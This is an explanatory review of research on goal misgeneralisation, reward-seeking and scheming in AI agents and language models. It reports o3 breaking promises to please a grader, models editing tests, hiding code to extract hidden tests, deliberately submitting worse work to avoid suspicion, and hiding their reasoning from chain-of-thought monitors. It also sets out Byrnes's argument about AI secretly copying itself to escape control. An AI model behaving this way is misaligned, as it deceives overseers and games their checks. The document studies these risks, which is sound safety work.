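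The misgeneralisation was easy to reduce. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. Even agents that had never trained on such levels missed the coin less often than a player that couldn't see it would have, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

"Run right" and "reach the end wall" also earned the same reward in training. To separate them, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In 114 trials, every agent that reached the wall passed through it and kept going right. Yet the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to the critic's values. The actor's behaviour therefore matched neither the designer's intended goal of reaching the coin nor the critic's high values near the wall.

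So an agent's value estimates don't show what it is pursuing, at least in this kind of system. The critic affected the actor only through updates during training, when the wall was always to the right.

### Training history and rare cases

Later experiments confirmed that varied training levels help. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn on the new levels without reward information. That problem is easier than the one Langosco and colleagues set, because their agents had never seen the new levels.

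*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst expected regret instead of maximising its average return. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Suppose one level in a thousand has its coin away from the end. An agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average, so a method that only roughly maximises the average may never correct it, but the agent's regret on that level is large. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist under approximate maximisation of expected return, but not under training that minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policies that the theory calls for. The designer also has to think of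 including levels where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing its rivals lead to different behaviour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learned a single target, and the rest learned two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects that included unfamiliar colours and shapes.

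The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in the training rewarded such consistency. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent. In about 90 percent of the pairs they had left out when fitting the scores, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. The agents also kept some attraction to their first target after learning the second. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. This resembles blocking in rabbits, and Rescorla's work on such effects partly inspired Brown and Young's predictive model.

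Their model gives each feature a value, scores an object by adding the values of its features, and simulates how training would change those values. Using 57 fitted parameters for a larger set of 298 agents, it predicted choices better than the alternatives they tried. It could also predict the choices of agents trained in two stages after being fitted only to agents trained in one. The order of the stages mattered in some individual comparisons, but a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well overall.

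These results would be hard to turn into general rules. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young used one network design, one training method and one training run per history, so they can't say whether a difference in network design, training method or training run explains the reversal.

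### Working backwards from behaviour

If the reward used in training doesn't settle the goal, an observer might try to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues connect their experiments with Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two reasons why more than one reward can explain the same behaviour.

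The first reason is that some changes to a reward, such as adding the potentials used in reward shaping, don't alter how it ranks policies. An observer can't detect these changes, but they don't affect what the agent does either. The second, more serious reason is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that call for different behaviour elsewhere, as with the coin and the end of the level.

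New environments can solve the second problem for any two goals that someone has thought to compare, as the permeable wall did for "run right" and "reach the wall". But behaviour also depends on what an agent expects, and an observer can often explain the same actions by attributing either a different goal or a different expectation to the agent.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. The test reversed this ratio, yet the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues say the agents learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But an agent whose only goal was to open chests would also collect extra keys if it still expected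 them to run out.

Their description better fits the behaviour of some agents. A corner of the game's screen shows pictures of the keys an agent is carrying, and these agents spent the rest of the run trying to reach those pictures. An attraction to the sight of keys seems to explain this better than an expectation of scarcity, since the agents were already carrying the keys.

### Agents that pursue the grader's approval

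So far the rival goals have been things in the environment, like walls and keys, but an agent might also learn to pursue reward itself, or the approval of whatever computes it. A capable agent may work out that something is scoring its work. Trying to satisfy the scorer would then help it score well in programming, mathematics and conversation. It would also help where the scorer makes mistakes, because an agent that simply does the task may score lower there.

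Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this reasoning in 2025 as the behavioural selection model. In this model, motivations inside an AI gain or lose influence during training, depending on whether the behaviour they cause leads training to strengthen or weaken them. An AI that wants reward would do well by this standard. So would an AI that wants something else in the long run and behaves well in training to keep its influence, or one with several narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. If all three behave identically in training, selection doesn't favour one over the others, just as it didn't favour pursuing the coin over pursuing the end of the level. One then has to ask which kind of motivation a network is likely to develop in the first place.

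Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that even the first possibility covers several goals. An AI might want to get a high reward for the whole task, to have each separate action reinforced, or to be the version its developer deploys. All three goals are simple and fit the training data, but they would lead to different behaviour if, for example, a developer offered to deploy a model that had scored badly. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders expects reinforcement learning to favour AIs that care about reward within the current task. But goals from before reinforcement learning might survive if nothing selects against them, and Anders thinks the outcome is not obvious.

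These predictions are hard to test because an AI that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developer intends will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

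They fine-tuned two duplicates of each saved copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One duplicate's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI had behaved, so the models couldn't imitate it. Both duplicates then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task they could complete only by breaking the promise.

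| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The experiment resembles outcome devaluation, but the researchers changed the copy's belief about the grader instead of the value of a food.

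They found a similar trend when the grader and another party supposedly disagreed about something trivial, such as whether a program should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their responses to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

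Reward hacking, getting reward in a way the designer didn't intend, seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's programming style shifted towards the style the grader supposedly preferred. The average shift was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The difference was smaller for Kimi K2.5, with a shift of 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

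It isn't clear that any of these models is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which requires a choice between reward and the task. Two of the experiments didn't force that choice, because a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark, and the grader in the promise experiment rewarded finishing the task. In a test that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late copy of o3 disregarded the user. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two of the saved copies acted to satisfy the grader in about 40 percent of cases, which is often but hardly "reliably".

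Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their evidence that the effect grew during training comes from a single run of one model family. Fine-tuning on the documents might have changed the models in other ways, although that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was so much larger late in training.

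Evidence from models' written reasoning is more disputed. On OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning went on. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, doubts their reading of the transcripts and quotes their statements that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noted that the released version of o3 scored lower than the saved copies, perhaps because OpenAI had since given it safety training.

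Some models have exploited the systems used to score them. Højmark and colleagues report that in tests by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about hidden tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion. But a model might cheat in one kind of test from a narrow habit, without caring about reward anywhere else.

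### Looking for goals inside networks

Researchers can also look for goals inside the network. A useful first step is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. But a network can contain information it never uses, and an agent that avoided cheese would need to keep track of it just as one that sought cheese would. To show that something inside an agent works as a goal, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

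In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice in 82.4 percent of cases, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese looked close, even after accounting for walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent had several goals and that the maze determined which one it pursued.

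They found that 11 of the 128 grids of activations about halfway through the network had high values at the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced those 11 grids with the corresponding ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed 40 percent of the time if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 percent if it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must have tracked its position too.

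The agent reached the new place through whatever passages the maze had, as one would expect of an agent pursuing a goal. But the edit may have changed only where the network registered the cheese, not its attraction to cheese, just as moving a rat's water doesn't change how thirsty the rat is. The high activation clearly does more than record a location, because it guides the agent there. It is harder to say whether the activation is the goal itself or information the agent uses to pursue its goal.

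In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked instead for plans in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. The agent had learned by a model-free method, without a built-in model of the game. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given a picture of the board. The combined predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

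To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then used directions from the probes to edit the agent's activations, marking the short route as one it would never use and pointing it towards the long one. For comparison, they made edits of the same size in random directions. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route.

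| Layer edited | Longer walk, plan edit | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push, plan edit | Longer push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edited plans therefore guided what the agent did. This also complicates the contrast between model-free and model-based learners, because the network had learned to work out the consequences of its moves even though its training method was model-free. The term "model-free" describes only the training method, so Turner's restriction to model-free policy gradients may still cover agents that plan.

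A plan to push a particular box to a particular target already looks like a small goal, since it represents an outcome and steers the agent towards it. But the experiment doesn't show whether these plans served a larger goal. The agent may have represented "all the boxes on targets" as something to achieve, or it may only have learned to extend routes from boxes to targets wherever it found them. Either would solve the puzzle in ordinary levels.

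Researchers have begun similar work on language models, looking for representations of the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe results from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5 percent of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

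The last result shows that the model used information about the grader to score well. It doesn't show that a high score was the model's goal, because an agent whose only goal was to do the task could also use the grader's tests to find out what the task required. To distinguish these goals, researchers would have to suppress the model's representation of the grader in tasks where the grader rewards the wrong thing. A model whose goal was to please the grader should then do the task better, even as its reward fell.

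## Rewards that see only behaviour

Researchers need access to a network's activations to suppress a model's representation of its grader. Most rewards in reinforcement learning don't use activations. A chess program's reward depends on who won, and a chatbot's usually depends on the text it produced. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control.

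### Curiosity as a reward

The best-known alternative is a reward for curiosity. In some games the first reward comes only after a long series of moves, and an agent that moves at random may never reach it. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) gave agents a reward equal to their error in predicting the results of their actions.

Suppose a rat presses a switch that turns on a lamp, and its reward equals its prediction error. At first it expects nothing to happen, so its error and reward are both 1. If it corrects half its error each time, its rewards for the next two presses are 0.5 and 0.25. A rat that learns more slowly, correcting a tenth of its error each time, would get 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the same three presses. Someone who saw only the presses and the lamp couldn't work out either rat's reward, because it depends on what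 the rat predicted.

This reward can fade before the agent has finished exploring, as *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) notes. A lamp that lights at random half the time causes the opposite problem. The rat's best prediction is 0.5, so its error is 0.5 on every press and it has a reason to keep pressing forever. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. The agents did surprisingly well, though the method had limitations in environments with randomness. One remedy is to reward disagreement between several predictive models. Once all of them have learned that the lamp lights half the time, they agree, and the lamp is no longer rewarding.

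A curiosity reward is still a single number that the agent tries to accumulate. It counts as a Markov reward if the state includes the rat's current prediction. Otherwise, two rats with the same policy could get different returns, and the return would no longer be a score for the policy. Bowling and colleagues' theorem can also cover such rewards, because a designer's observations can include readings from inside the network as well as camera images. Reward maximisation therefore doesn't restrict designers to rewards based only on behaviour, and any characteristic weakness of behaviour-only rewards comes from the choice of inputs.

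### Honesty and not getting caught

Byrnes's argument has roughly four steps:

1. A behaviour-only reward can penalise only the dishonesty that someone detects. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught.
2. Detection is never perfect, and an agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes break a rule and get away with it.
3. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently, so the agent ends up with the motive that has the exception.
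4. A capable agent will apply this motive to much bigger opportunities, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. A free copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal.

To illustrate the first three steps, a cleaning robot might get a reward of 1 for a floor that looks clean, minus 0.2 for effort if it puts the rubbish in the bin. Sweeping the rubbish under a rug takes no effort, but the robot gets −1 if an inspector lifts the rug.

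| What the robot does | Average reward if the inspector looks 90% of the time | If the inspector looks 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the bin | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always uses the rug | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| Uses the rug only when the inspector won't look | 0.82 | 0.802 |

More frequent inspection reduces the advantage of selective cheating from 0.02 to 0.002 but doesn't eliminate it. The robot can cheat selectively only if it can predict when the inspector will look.

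Byrnes claims that the AI would want to escape if it were sure of getting away with it, but leaves open whether it will ever be sure. His claim is mainly about "brain-like AGI", a future system with broadly human abilities and algorithms similar to the brain's. He expects it to use a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. He extends the argument to future language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he said wasn't true of 2025 models. He admits that his positive case isn't conclusive, because training often misses strategies that would earn more reward. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), a longer version of the argument, he writes that he had long been confused about whether such systems would scheme.

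### Objections and replies

Byrnes argues that training can teach an agent to make exceptions to "follow the rules", even if it might otherwise favour the simpler rule without them. He notes that agents already learn exceptions that help to predict reward, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity might decide the matter if the agent had no evidence, but this agent has seen that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded. The CoinRun results give him some support, since a few training levels with the coin elsewhere noticeably changed what the agents pursued. But ghosts turn blue often and visibly, and if chances to cheat are rare and hard to recognise, training may never separate two motives that differ by 0.002 in average reward.

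Developers could also try to catch more dishonesty, for example with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that punishing an AI for falling for them would change what it wants. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and would walk out if a riot left the front door open. Byrnes thinks the AI would likewise learn only which opportunities are traps. But the comparison assumes part of what it is supposed to show, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, and the dispute is about whether training would give an AI such a desire at all.

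The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that detection might improve along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants could stop an agent from gradually moving from flattery to manipulation, but he says they would still miss some rule-breaking. A commenter on the essay replied that imperfect assistants would be enough if the agent couldn't systematically exploit them. The robot example supports this, because a robot that can't predict the inspector does best by always using the bin.

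Byrnes answered with the analogy of a child whose enjoyment of climbing trees may lead him to want to go to outer space. His parents can easily stop him from going, but to prevent the wish they would have had to keep him off every tree and hill. Similarly, Byrnes thinks an AI that succeeds at breaking rules a few times in trivial ways could come to like breaking rules in general. This reply depends almost entirely on the fourth step. The experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that motives can generalise in unintended ways, but they don't show that small acts of cheating lead to a desire for power.

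Another commenter proposed that the reward function penalise uncertainty about unfamiliar plans, for example by subtracting five standard deviations from its reward estimate. A novel plan with an estimated reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would then score −0.1, and a familiar plan with 0.7 and 0.02 would score 0.6. Byrnes had already objected that penalising anything unfamiliar would also rule out good new ideas. The commenter answered that the agent could investigate a new idea safely until the uncertainty fell. This should help when the reward estimate is uncertain, but a lie that the reward function scores as honest with little uncertainty would get through.

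Short-horizon training targets the fourth step. In one such method, MONA, an overseer scores each action by how sensible it looks for the long run, and the eventual results don't affect the agent's reward. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a secret plan that would succeed only next year. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make AI less capable. He also suspects that such an agent could acquire long-term desires by accident, but he presents this only as a possible failure.

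The commenter who had defended imperfect assistants pointed out that ordinary training also rewards only what happens within a limited period, which is currently short, so Byrnes should conclude only that behaviour-only rewards might lead to scheming, not that they inevitably will. Byrnes replied that in a brain-like system, the length of training doesn't limit how far ahead the agent plans. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. The example shows that a planner can care about outcomes far beyond anything it has experienced, but by Byrnes's own account, some of a child's desires come from drives that respond to more than behaviour.

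Developers routinely train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's judgements scores the chatbot's answers. The resulting chatbots don't appear to be plotting to seize power, which might seem to refute the argument. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a weak form of reinforcement learning. The models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and developers limit how much the later training can change them. Without that limit, he says, a model would end up producing harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over.

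He is less confident about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a software test, determines the reward. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He thinks such training probably hadn't led to scheming by 2025, but that a great deal more of it might, partly because it would dilute the good behaviour that models pick up in pretraining.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a report that a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. Byrnes says developers know how to train away the obvious lies of the earlier model o3, and that he worries about deception nobody notices. Models' records of honesty or deception are therefore hard to use as evidence for or against his view, because an honest model and a successful schemer would both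 appear honest, and a model that gets caught isn't yet the kind he fears.

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader, which is more informative. They also warn that penalising a reward-seeking model may only teach it what the grader rewards in that setting, without changing its preferences. They cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

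### Rewarding signs of good thoughts

A reward that also depended on the robot's plans could penalise the robot for intending to use the rug, even if nobody lifted the rug. That would remove the first step of the argument. Byrnes believes evolution did something like this in people. He thinks the innate drives behind morality, norm-following and self-image depend on what a person is thinking as well as what they do.

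The designer, however, can reward only a readable sign of good thoughts. Suppose one of the robot's activations is high whenever it plans to use the rug, and the designer penalises high values. Training can remove the penalty by stopping the robot from making such plans, or by shifting the plans to other activations. If using the rug still sometimes earns more reward than using the bin, training may favour the shift. A commenter on Byrnes's essay likewise suggested that an AI might learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks his pessimistic argument applies to curiosity, which isn't a behaviour-only reward but still makes AI harder to align. He says he hasn't yet explained exactly how the argument fails for other internal rewards.

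With language models, the sign is often easier to read, because many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is itself visible behaviour, but it can reveal plans that the answer doesn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. Research summarised in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) found that models penalised for such statements could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

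OpenAI now advises against this kind of training. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on the evidence developers should have before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines say automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning.

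Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) examined cases in which graders had read the chain of thought during training. The evidence made OpenAI less worried about those incidents, though it still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning a less reliable guide to behaviour. An outside reviewer from Redwood Research mostly agreed.

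Keeping the reasoning away from graders protects it as a warning sign, but prevents developers from using it to reward better motives. Even then, it may become less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI reports that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

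*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding reasoning for being informative instead of for being good. It measures informativeness with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the robot uses the bin and the rug equally often and always writes down which it will use, its reasoning carries one bit of information about its action. If it writes "tidy the floor" every time, its reasoning carries none. The robot doesn't lose any of this reward by writing that it will use the rug, so it has no incentive to conceal the plan.

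Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. In principle, a robot could earn the same reward with a private code, writing "blue" before using the rug and "green" before using the bin. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in their tests, since monitors also became better at predicting unsafe answers from models whose reasoning was already readable.

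## Whether language models have goals

Training a model to reveal its plans makes sense only if it has plans, and a plan is normally meant to achieve some goal. Richard Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, that language models lack goals and therefore aren't intelligent. Part of his argument depends on defining goals by reward.

### Sutton's argument

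Sutton's remarks in the interview amount to roughly this argument:

1. Intelligence requires goals, as McCarthy's definition implies. A system without goals merely behaves.
2. A goal has to be about changing the world.
3. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The tokens arrive whatever the model predicts, so predicting them well changes nothing.
4. While people are using the model, nothing makes one reply better than another, because the model gets no feedback about what it should have said.
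5. A language model therefore has no substantive goal and isn't intelligent.

The second step doesn't come from the reward framework. A designer could give a system a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, even if its predictions had no effect on what happened next. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that reward can express every goal. This leaves open whether every reward expresses a goal, so he can consistently deny that this one does. But he needs some other reason to deny it, especially since he also told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary.

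The fourth step does depend on the framework. Sutton said that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever gets reward, and that without a goal nothing is better or worse. This makes reward necessary for having a goal, but someone who defines goals differently can disagree. For example, a chess-playing network that has finished training gets no reward for winning its next game, yet it may still give up a knight to force checkmate.

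Psychologists also withhold the food when they test whether a rat is pursuing it. Sutton could reply that the rat still has a reward function, since its body would respond if a pellet arrived, whereas a chatbot has nothing comparable. That difference is real, but the chess network doesn't have a reward function either.

### Training and use

When Sutton asked what goal a language model has, Patel answered "next token prediction". Both were therefore discussing the training objective, which the trained system need not pursue. Turner made this point about reward, and Rothschild made a similar one about simple training rules.

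Sutton would probably answer that the models only mimic people, who do have goals. This seems right for a model that writes a burglar's lines in a story. The answer is less convincing when software carries out the commands a model writes, because a model that imitates a travel agent well enough will actually buy a ticket.

The third step also describes training better than use. In the first stage of training, the next token comes from existing text, so the model can't influence it. In use, the model's own tokens enter the conversation and affect what the user or the software does next. Sutton himself described the next token as what the model should say, and therefore as an action.

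Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Patel cited models that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience. He said that models working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and are "in some way given that goal".

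This concession creates a difficulty for the fourth step. If Sutton meant that reward during training gives the model its goal, then a goal can outlast the reward. If he meant that the problem in the prompt gives the model its goal, then words can give a model a goal.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, treat reinforcement learning on language models as a possible start to the kind of AI they favour. Their examples include AlphaProof, which trained on about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. The claim that language models have no goals therefore applies most clearly to models trained only to predict text.

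### Goals stated in words

A language model can also adopt a goal in one conversation and drop it in the next. For example, a user might ask it to book a quiet restaurant for four people on Friday. This request differs from a reward function in several ways.

The request mentions a restaurant, a day and quietness, so the model can use what it already knows about restaurants before it tries to book one. An agent that receives only a reward of 1 or 0 after each booking might have to book many restaurants before it discovers that noise matters.

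The model can also question the request, for example by asking whether a table near the kitchen would be quiet enough, or misread it and book the wrong Friday. An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a reward of 1, but not by misunderstanding its wording, because the reward is only a number.

Finally, a model asked to find a quiet restaurant can act on the request without any further reward. Earlier training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, helps explain why it follows instructions, but only the request explains why it is looking for a quiet restaurant. People in an experiment similarly learned from an unfamiliar image because the experimenter had told them to aim for it.

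Sutton would probably object that the model doesn't learn from what happens. He told Patel that a language model can answer a question about what will happen next, but won't adjust if something else happens. Patel replied that models change their approach partway through a problem. Sutton's paper with Silver seems to support Patel here, because its definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm includes adaptation within a conversation, based on feedback from the environment. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries another fix would meet that definition.

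A language model could have a goal during a conversation even if it forgets what it learned when the conversation ends. Similarly, a person with amnesia who forgets by evening why he went to the shop still had a goal while he was walking there.

A defender of reward maximisation can treat a user's request as part of the state, as in goal-conditioned problems, and give a reward of 1 whenever the outcome satisfies the request. This works formally, but someone has to determine which outcomes satisfy which requests. The reward function would then be derived from the meaning of the request.

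### Measuring how hard a model tries

Most attempts to measure goal-directedness measure behaviour. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed testing whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. But an agent that is trying hard may still do badly because it lacks skill.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from skill by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow:

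$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{return with full use of abilities} - \text{random return}}$$

All three returns are averages, and the random return comes from choosing actions at random. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it any number of times, though each measurement has random error.

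With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. A model that could always identify the tallest pair, but builds towers that average 16.5 cm, gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice and scores 0.75. A model whose measuring skills limit it to an average of 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of the task separately. For example, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how well it should do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five.

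Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

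A low score doesn't imply that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short. A model that prioritised brevity over towers would score badly even if it pursued brevity perfectly.

### Holding on to a goal under pressure

Another approach is to test whether a model keeps to a goal when pushed towards another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else, to tell the model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The model then received news articles and emails from employees arguing for the other goal, none of which instructed it to switch.

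The drift score compares a model's investments under pressure with those the same model made without pressure. If a model put 80 percent of its budget into stocks that fitted its goal without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, average drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift was considerably lower when the prompt called the goal the model's "one and only goal".

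*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, some of these models continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

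This gives Sutton some support, because a model that copies its predecessor's mistakes despite having the correct goal in its prompt seems to be imitating the record it was given. Arike and colleagues also linked drift to a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns. However, imitation doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.1 abandoned the pattern and followed the prompt.

Menon and colleagues also found evidence of models misreading prompts. GPT-5-mini didn't follow its goal perfectly when it was not explicit in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but it followed the goal consistently when this was clear. The researchers couldn't tell whether such models were uncertain about what the prompt meant or were interpreting it to suit preferences they already had.

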